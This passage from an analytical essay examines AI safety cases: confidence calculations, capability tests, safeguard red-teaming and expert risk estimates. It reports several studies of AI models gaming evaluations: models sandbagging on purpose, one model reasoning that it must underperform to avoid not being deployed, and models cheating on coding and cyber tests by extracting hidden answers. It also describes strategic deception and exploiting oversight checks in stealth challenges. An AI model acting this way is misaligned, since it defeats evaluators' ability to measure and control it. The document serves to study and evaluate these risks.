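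We can't learn anything about a real model from the 0.2, because its inputs were assumptions. The 99.3% is more informative, since it follows from the number of components and the target. It also shows that in both calculations a more thorough safety case tends to get a lower score, a problem Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. Stating one more uncertain side-claim lowers confidence in the case, so an author can get a higher score by leaving it out.

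To get real inputs, Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method with AI models in place of the experts. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 roles such as technology futurist and macroeconomist. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the panel's answers and answered again. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds.

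They first checked the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. Its members also tended to disagree more when the panel was wrong, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

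Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters from the template was to hold up. The panel rated seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the worry that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model schemes to get around fine-tuning. Ten runs of the whole process gave similar answers, which they count in favour of the process.

Agreement among fifty copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent experts, because the copies have the same training and probably the same blind spots, whatever roles they play. The Metaculus questions were also an imperfect check, because they concerned events with known outcomes, whereas nobody knew the right answer for any of the eight defeaters. Barrett and colleagues suggest using such estimates to decide which doubts to investigate first, starting with those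 that are easy to check and likely to prove justified. They do not propose treating the estimates as a final verdict.

If monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, Assurance 2.0 calls for an estimate of the resulting risk. But nobody can put a number on that risk, because nobody knows how likely an unknown attack is or how much harm it would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers may have to rely more on resilience, the ability to withstand whatever happens. Overall, they found it hard to quantify confidence but thought that trying to do so could improve a safety case. Rushby notes on his website that Arcadia Impact, the organisation behind their study, has since used Assurance 2.0 for an external review of Google DeepMind's inability case.

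### Whether the calculations can be trusted

Barrett and colleagues chose Assurance 2.0 partly because its inventors claimed to have answered an earlier critique of such calculations. Graydon and Holloway made that critique in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a NASA report with a journal version in 2017. They examined twelve techniques, five of which used Bayesian networks. Most of the others used Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence against it, or a related theory.

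The inventors of a technique had usually supported it with a single worked example that gave a believable answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could and then changed the inputs, often to extremes. Nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible results. The other three could not be tested this way because none came with a suitable worked example.

In six of the techniques, good evidence in one place could hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. In an example with 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence for one of them from strong support to strong counterevidence. The calculated sufficiency of the argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the system still counted as acceptable. They then treated 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the figure dropped to 0.08. The way the hazards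 were listed affected the result far more than the counterevidence did. Three of the techniques were sensitive to this kind of choice.

One technique gave 89% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut the analyst's confidence in the list to 0.1%, the technique still gave 86% confidence in safety, although an analyst with those beliefs would be almost certain that the list had gaps.

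One technique for assessing confidence asks, among other things, whether a different person checked the hazard log and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long record of incompetence, one of whom wrote the log while the other checked it. Since there is plenty of information about their competence, even though all of it is bad, an analyst who answered the questions as worded could conclude with very high confidence that the log was trustworthy.

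Only two of the techniques had any empirical support. For one, 31 master's students assessed a small set of arguments, but the researchers used the same answers to set up the technique and to evaluate it. For the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, and the rest were neutral. Graydon and Holloway point out that the experts had no data on the technique's accuracy, so their opinions could not show that it was accurate.

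They concluded that nobody should use these techniques to help decide whether a critical system may operate until there is better evidence that the techniques work. Their examples show that the techniques can fail, but not how often, and they did not conclude that probability theory is wrong. To get better evidence, they proposed checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

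Repeatable results would not be enough, because a technique that always answered "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. The same objection applies to the AI panel, which gave similar answers over repeated runs. Many practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of these methods and one had a positive view.

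### A revised method

In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby gave two main reasons why Assurance 2.0 should avoid many of these problems: it applies probabilities only to arguments that have passed a check for soundness, and its calculations were conservative. They have since given up much of the second defence. In their 2025 report, they no longer recommend either of the calculations that Barrett and colleagues used, except in some circumstances. Those calculations always gave very low results near the top of an argument, and the results depended little on the argument itself.

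Their new method starts from the reason a claim has several sub-claims. The table applies it to two sub-claims, each with a hypothetical confidence of 90%, and leaves out doubt about side-claims.

| How the sub-claims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| They give independent support for the same claim | Multiply the doubts: 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) | 99% |
| One covers only ground that the other already covers | Take the higher figure | 90% |
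| Each covers a separate half of the risk | Take the weighted average | 90% |
| Both must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences: 0.9 × 0.9 | 81% |

The seven-day claim about cyberattacks belongs in the last row, because the developer must detect the attack, revise the safety case and shut down the model in time. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves use that example to show where their old approach is still correct. The low result therefore reflects more than a bad formula, because a plan that fails if any one of its parts fails needs very reliable parts.

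The new method gives much higher figures elsewhere, but those figures depend on the side-claims. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessors are only 90% confident that the methods are different enough, it falls to 89.5%, lower than for testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying several assumptions when nobody knows how closely the evidence is linked.

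Bloomfield and Rushby also state that the new method is not open to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That claim seems to depend heavily on the check for soundness. Suppose a system has 20 equally important hazards, with 95% confidence that the developer has controlled each of 19 and 5% confidence for the other. The weighted average is 90.5%, which almost hides the low confidence in the twentieth, much as the older techniques did. Bloomfield and Rushby can reply that this case should never reach the calculation, because the evidence for the twentieth hazard would fail the soundness check. That is a good reply if someone carries out the check properly, but it means that the protection comes from human judgement rather than the arithmetic.

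Choosing a row in the table also takes judgement. Two sub-claims about separate hazards could go in the third row, as shares of the total risk, or in the fourth, if the top-level claim is that the developer has controlled both. The third row gives 90% and the fourth gives 81%, so a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer the third.

Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples both for and against the use of numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously concerned about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. In safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby see numbers mainly as a way to compare parts of an argument and decide where more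 evidence is worth the effort. This use is more modest than deciding whether a system may operate, and the objections to it are weaker. A developer can learn that one sub-claim limits confidence in the whole case without believing that the overall figure is accurate.

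## Tests of what a model can do

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues later tried to score. The template is an inability argument, and in 2024 most developers relied on such arguments, explicitly or not. Google still does so openly. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it accepts the risk of releasing a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed for serious harm.

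The evidence for an inability argument comes mainly from capability tests, which measure what a model can do when it tries. To base a safety claim on a test score, the developer has to decide which attacks to worry about, which tasks can stand in for them, how to run those tasks, and what score would be a concern. Goemans and colleagues assign no probability to the conclusion because they think nobody can yet reliably estimate risk from test scores.

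### The cyber template, link by link

In the template, a risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks to spare, wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as the water supply. The developer claims that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Developers may concentrate on the easiest risk models, since an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

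The obvious defeater is a missing attack path. Goemans and colleagues note that governments keep some methods of attack secret, and suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. The template's definition of help, or "uplift", excludes other paths, such as a model helping a non-expert launch a thousand attacks instead of one without raising their skill level. Goemans and colleagues leave this gap for later research. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, adds that attackers might combine several models, each of which looked safe in its own tests. The rule about easy risk models also assumes that the same tasks are easy for AI models and for people.

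The template then uses capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks. In these, the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The challenges are easy to grade, but a score means little until the developer knows how a non-expert and an apprentice would do on them with only a search engine. A dangerous model may fail challenges that are harder than the real attack, and a harmless model may be judged dangerous because it passes easier ones. Goemans and colleagues are more worried about the first mistake, since a company that wants to release its model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly. They also warn that adding up scores on separate skills may hide what a model can do when it combines them.

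Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how much test results depend on the choice of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google's 12 hard challenges, most of which test one skill at a time. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack, in which every stage must succeed. Google relied on the second result, which it called preliminary, to conclude that the model was below its critical level for cyberattacks. But 13 challenges is a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model able to complete a fifth of such attacks would have about a 5% chance of failing all 13.

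The test setting matters as much as the tasks. Testers can let the model work alone, let a person guide it, or run an uplift experiment, which compares volunteers who have the model's help with volunteers who don't. An uplift experiment tests the claim about the data analyst most directly, but it is expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as criminals. Goemans and colleagues also want automated tests, because a skilled attacker could build the model into an agent that does better than a person typing questions.

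In any setting, testers must also draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. For the most capable attackers, the template requires repeated rounds of better prompts, added tools and further training on worked solutions, until more effort brings little improvement. Even then, other groups may know unpublished tricks, and a government might train the model on a private database of software flaws. The template addresses both defeaters by setting the level of concern low enough to leave a margin.

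The test result supports only the lowest claim, that the model scored below a certain level in a certain setting. An independent reviewer can check the result for errors. But Goemans and colleagues assume, without offering evidence, that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might be too low. Cheating by models has since emerged as a third reason, and testers are unsure how to score a model that cheats.

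### A claim about new kinds of attack

Feakins and colleagues, the York critics, object in particular to the part of the template that claims the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues imagined a seven-day response for this part. Three items of evidence sit directly beneath the claim, on monitoring, revision of the safety case and emergency shutdown. No argument connects them to the claim, and the critics think this omits a core part of the notation.

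This is a fairly minor complaint about the diagram. Goemans and colleagues also attach evidence directly to narrower claims, and their text does explain why they turned to monitoring.

The logical gap is more serious. The claim is that the model poses no risk of a new attack, but the three items of evidence would show that the developer can respond to one. An explicit argument would also need the premise that the developer responds before serious harm occurs. Goemans and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt this premise, similar to the defeaters in Barrett and colleagues' trial, and note that monitoring may catch harm from downloaded models too late.

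The York objection is therefore right about this claim, and adding a box would not be enough to repair it. The developer could instead claim only that it would contain the harm from new attacks. The evidence would fit that weaker claim better, but the argument would no longer be an inability argument, because it would depend on the developer's response rather than on limits to the model's abilities.

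### Google's argument from stealth

Google DeepMind has used an inability argument for a different danger, that a model might secretly work against the people who run it. Phuong and colleagues made the argument in 2025, and Google applied it to Gemini 3 Pro that November. To cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, a model would need both basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use facts about its own setting, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled people. Showing that it lacks either one would therefore be enough for the argument.

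Eleven challenges tested situational awareness. In one, the model's settings limit it to very short outputs, but the task requires a long one, so the model has to notice the limit and edit its own settings. In a stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so a model scores highest by working out how to exploit the checks.

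Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, with 50 attempts at each. Its results were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, but it scored higher on some awareness challenges and much lower on one stealth challenge. Google concluded that the model had not reached the first of its two levels of concern, and therefore had not reached the stricter second level.

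The scores fit that conclusion, but Google described these tests as exploratory and had set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk based on them. A reader can't tell whether a score of six out of eleven on the awareness challenges would have changed the decision. The low stealth score is also hard to interpret, because a generally stronger model may have become worse at that task, or the testers may not have got its best performance. They also tested an earlier version of the model, and Google expected the final version to perform similarly because its general abilities had not changed much.

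The argument mattered because outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Fifteen small challenges therefore helped to justify releasing the model despite the testers' worrying finding.

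The public evidence was thinner for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported gains on its tests for misalignment but gave no details, and called the model too inconsistent to be a concern. In April 2026, Google added a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness to its framework, to catch significant risks at a lower level of ability than before. Google may still release a model that reaches this level on the basis of a trustworthiness argument, if it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies that the risk requires.

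### Models that underperform on purpose

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Experiments soon gave reason to question this, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information, and it did. In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it they would not deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The second experiment comes closer to showing a model sandbagging for its own reasons, though the researchers supplied both the goal and the incentive.

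The most informative study for safety cases, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), tested whether evaluators could catch a sandbagging model. It divided researchers into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, their scores had to rise by at least ten percentage points on at least one test, to prove that they had the ability. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the evaluators.

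The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. In a second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. It then caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

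But training worked much better for removing sandbagging. Training on a single correct worked answer from the same test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. Training also raised the scores of some harmless models, so the blue team couldn't treat a rise as proof of sandbagging. This matters less for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know what the model can do and can use the higher score whatever held the model back before.

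This remedy has limits. Training on tests where the model was not sandbagging failed to restore its performance on the tests where it was. The developer therefore needs a correct answer to the dangerous task, and may not have one. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models locked with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and the study used only ten models and one blue team, too few to calculate how often the method would fail.

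Two studies from April 2026 looked for a sign of sandbagging in models' answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from neuropsychology. A person who knows nothing should score at the level of chance on a multiple-choice test, so someone who scores well below that probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them. But when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that 31.8% of the answers were option E and 26.1% were option F. A check for scores below chance could miss such a model, but an uneven spread of answers across positions might reveal it. It is unclear whether larger models, or models that sandbag without instructions, would show the same pattern.

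A model's written reasoning can also reveal sandbagging. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts designed to provoke deliberate underperformance. In 99.3% of cases, the model's reasoning included a decision to underperform, and that decision caused the wrong answer. On programming tasks, models' reasoning included the same intention, but they wrote correct code anyway. This is mildly encouraging for cyber tests, which often involve code. But the red team in the auditing game had trained underperformance directly into its models, so they produced no such reasoning. Finding no plan to sandbag in the transcripts therefore rules out only sandbagging that a model reasons through in writing.

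### Models that cheat

A test can also produce a score that nobody knows how to interpret, as METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

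GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
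| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

An inability argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and none of these figures provides a good one. Counting cheating as failure may make the result too low, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success produces a score that mixes skill at the task with skill at finding flaws in the test.

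METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded, from other OpenAI test scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. That judgement is reasonable, but a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump, which a capability test should detect. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

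In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved two of eleven cyber challenges through unintended shortcuts. Experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them as successes. This rule is more cautious for judging whether a model is dangerous, whereas METR's usual rule suits measuring how well a model completes tasks as intended. A safety case should state which rule its test used, because the same behaviour can raise or lower the score.

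The Decoder reports that five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic all cheated in cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Testers who didn't read the transcripts would have mistaken some of these attempts for ordinary results.

### How long a result lasts

A test result for one fixed model stays correct when a competitor releases a better model, but new tools can make it misleading, as web search did for the imaginary company's assistant. Claims about what AI models in general can't do go out of date even faster.

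The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out long cyberattacks on a practice network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the increase from three to six, but not the change from no model finishing to several successes.

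The institute's other network, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. In early May, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had completed it. Later that month, AISI reported that the newer Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A safety case that relied on the earlier report would have needed revision within weeks.

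Openly available models lag behind closed ones. By July, GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, had got as far on "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. This catching up limits how long any argument can rely on attackers having only weaker models. Developers also can't withdraw a downloadable model if the original tests turn out to have missed something.

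Tests also become less useful as models improve. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, so Google needed the 13 new ones to learn more. According to The Decoder, every leading model has solved all of the AI Security Institute's basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026, so those tasks can no longer support an inability argument for any of these models.

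Google tries to allow for this with "alert thresholds", set low enough to give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. The faster models improve, the sooner such a margin runs out. AISI cites a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of software tasks that models can complete. At that rate, if the level of concern is four times what the current model can do, the margin would last two doublings, or about eight and a half months. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max low-risk partly because of its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Even the lowest of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than four times as long.

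A low score is therefore good evidence for the narrow claim that a particular version of a model, with certain tools and a certain amount of computing power, did not complete certain tasks. It is the strongest evidence that the model can't carry out a real attack when the tasks are easier than that attack and the testers have trained a copy of the model on worked answers. The AI Security Institute's networks are useful here because nobody defends them and the attacker starts with access. A model that made no progress on them would be unlikely to break into a well-defended network.

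For the same reason, a success on those networks doesn't prove that a model could carry out a real attack. But the developer can no longer use the test to support the inability argument. The developer then has to find a harder, more realistic test that the model still fails, or argue that safeguards will prevent the harm.

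## Tests of safeguards and expert estimates of risk

A developer that can't argue that its model is unable to give dangerous help must show that safeguards keep that help from people who would misuse it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer of an AI assistant. The developer measures how long skilled people take to get past the safeguards, then uses a mathematical model to turn that time into an estimate of risk. Experts supply most of the other numbers in the model, so the conclusion depends on their judgement at least as much as on the test.

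### The misuse safety case

The top-level claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a set limit. Three claims support it:

- C1: The assistant can raise this class of risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- C2: If the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its policies, the risk from that route stays below the limit.
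- C3: The developer will keep the safeguards in place, and they will remain effective, for as long as the assistant is in use.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, so C1 has to exclude everyone else, including the microbiologist whom the imaginary chat assistant company overlooked. Clymer and colleagues at least state this exclusion as a claim that a reviewer can challenge, but the only evidence they list for it is experts' interpretation of the capability tests.

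Most of the detail is under C2, where the developer must show that it can correct a problem within a month, that its tests do not understate the risk a month ahead, and that the forecast is below the limit. The main test also needs four supporting claims: the requests resemble those a novice would make, the safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones in use, the red team is at least as able as the novices, and the assistant behaves the same way in the test as in use. Clymer and colleagues support the last claim partly by arguing that models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That judgement was about the models of early 2025, so a developer would need new evidence for later ones.

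### Timing the red team

Experts on the threat write a set of requests that represent the help a novice would need. The red team tries to get the answers from the protected assistant, in any order and with any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected assistant would give. The developer records and plots the number of requests each person fulfils against the hours they spend. If the curve stays low for a long time, the safeguards make each answer slow to obtain.

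The imaginary developer uses several safeguards together. It trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers that block such requests and harmful answers, checks users' identities, bans accounts, pays for reports of weaknesses and fixes weaknesses daily. Bans would leave the red team little time to look for weaknesses, so the main test does not enforce them but adds time to a tester's total whenever that tester would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use.

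A lazy red team would produce the same low curve as a strong safeguard, so reviewers also need evidence about the team. In the example, contractors receive bonuses for success, own no shares in the developer and lose their place if they do much worse than their colleagues. Members of the public can also take part, and the developer pays them only for requests they fulfil.

### From hours to risk

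The uplift model estimates how much harm the assistant adds. For any situation, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after an investment of time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest. Clymer and colleagues call p the "time-cost curve" and f the "willingness to pay" distribution, although the payment is in time. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R without any assistant. (Their printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

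The red team's results change the curve p. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) days to get past the safeguards for r requests, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

This means the novice makes the same progress as with an unprotected assistant, but later. Suppose that 60 requests at two a day would take 30 days, and that getting past the safeguards adds 45 days. The novice then needs 75 days to have the same chance of success. If the delays are spread evenly, someone who gives up after 30 days has made only as much progress as they would have made in 12 days with an unprotected assistant.

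A simpler calculation with invented figures shows how the result supports C0. If novices make 100 attempts a year and 0.10% would succeed without the assistant, the expected number of events is 0.10 a year. If 0.15% succeed with the safeguarded assistant, the number rises to 0.15. The assistant adds 0.05 events a year, so the claim holds if the limit is 0.10 extra events a year. (A real limit for a catastrophe would be far lower.) But if the red team missed an easy way past the safeguards and the true success rate is 0.40%, the assistant adds 0.30 events, three times the limit, and the claim fails even though the argument is the same.

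Only one of the model's inputs comes directly from the safeguard test:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| Time novices are willing to invest | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
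| Requests a novice makes per day | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red team's measurements, with some extrapolation and expert adjustment |

In the invented calculation, the 100 attempts and the 0.10% are judgements. The 0.15% combines judgements with the red team's measurements, and the limit is a decision about how much risk to accept.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. If the assistant's reputation doubled the number to 200, a success rate of 0.15% would produce 0.30 events, or 0.20 more than without the assistant, and the claim would fail even though the red team had missed nothing. A developer could allow for this by using a higher figure for attempts, but only if it anticipated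 the increase. In the example, the evidence that the experts chose cautious figures is another expert assessment.

### Policies for after release

The number of people looking for weaknesses grows after release, and one of them may publish a method that works for almost any request. The imaginary developer therefore follows three policies:

- Before release, it tests the assistant's abilities and safeguards, and releases it only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
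- During use, it keeps testing. The red team may work for months and use any method that becomes available to novices.
- If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices need time to turn answers into harm. Responding within a month would not protect against harms that take only a few days or a few requests, which they leave as an open problem. The main evidence that the company would respond promptly is its own policy, and Barrett and colleagues had already raised the concern that a company under pressure might ignore its own emergency protocol.

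Real safeguard tests had covered parts of this procedure by the time the example appeared. The AI Security Institute had published a five-step guide to testing safeguards, which the example follows. Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to a model it released in May 2025, and researchers had tested classifiers of the kind used in the example in thousands of hours of red teaming. However, tests by the American and British government institutes in 2024 had indicated that existing models were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks.

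These exercises show how hard it is to get past particular safeguards, but Clymer and colleagues find the results difficult to connect to decisions about release. A large total of hours does not show how long one person needs for each request, which is an input to the uplift model. It also does not show how long a novice would persist or how useful the answers would be. A good result could therefore support the claim that safeguards slow attackers down, but not C0.

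### Panels of experts

A Delphi panel can supply the inputs that depend on expert judgment. To estimate how long novices will keep trying, for example, each expert would give a best guess and a plausible range, read the others' reasons, and then answer again. The developer would combine the final answers and keep their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried a version of this on one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware. They told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, the experts then estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could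 solve that task. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The experts worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same information. For the fourth challenge, the final answers in one group were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both answers in the other were 33%. The first group thought the AI model added at least 30 percentage points, and the second thought it added 8. Members of the first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so help with hard problems would matter a lot. The second group thought that real attacks involve many connected problems, unlike the isolated puzzles in the test.

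Murray and colleagues conclude that more capture-the-flag tests would not resolve this disagreement, and recommend tests closer to real attacks. The study was small. Seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two for misreading it. Each challenge got only 15 minutes. But the disagreement matters for a safety case, because a developer could get a very different estimate of risk from the same test results by choosing one group of experts over the other.

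Discussion helped with some misunderstandings. One expert's estimate for the easiest challenge fell from 75% to 30% between rounds. A panel can correct such errors more easily than it can settle what a test score means for the real world.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

In a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to whole attacks. They built nine Bayesian networks for scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each network combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Unlike the example safety case, the networks allow for AI increasing the number of attackers.

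An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the network multiplies the chance of success at each stage, given that the previous stage succeeded. Where either of two independent techniques would be enough, it calculates the chance of success as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For example, made-up chances of 30% and 20% give 44%. An AI model's test scores change the network's estimates for the stages and the other factors. A computer then draws many random values from the experts' ranges, using one expert's answers at a time, to produce a range for the yearly damage.

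Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part, and they covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Even that one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the full set of scenarios, Murray and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the network multiplied these estimates together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, but as with Barrett and colleagues' AI panel, this may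 reflect a lack of variety.

The AI models of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to simulated experts who thought AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges those experts gave. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The networks also assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous abilities, so a developer would still need a red team to find out how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

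The networks are more useful for locating disagreement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that most work on catastrophic AI risk leaves uncertainty implicit in narratives or sets of scenarios. In a Bayesian network, a critic can change one number and see how much the result changes, but can't do this for a path that nobody included. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers fault trees and similar methods for analyzing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, but instead uses methods that look for unsafe interactions and gradual changes in ordinary working practice, which a fixed chain of steps may miss.

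### How accurate the experts are

Researchers can soon check some expert estimates against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that in late 2025, the median expert on its panel predicted that the best AI model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. One reader pointed out that the test was small, since 33% meant five correct answers out of 15, but the institute had also found that experts underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

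Raising every expert estimate of AI risk to correct for this could be a mistake, because some forecasts are already too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI help. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only about 5% did.

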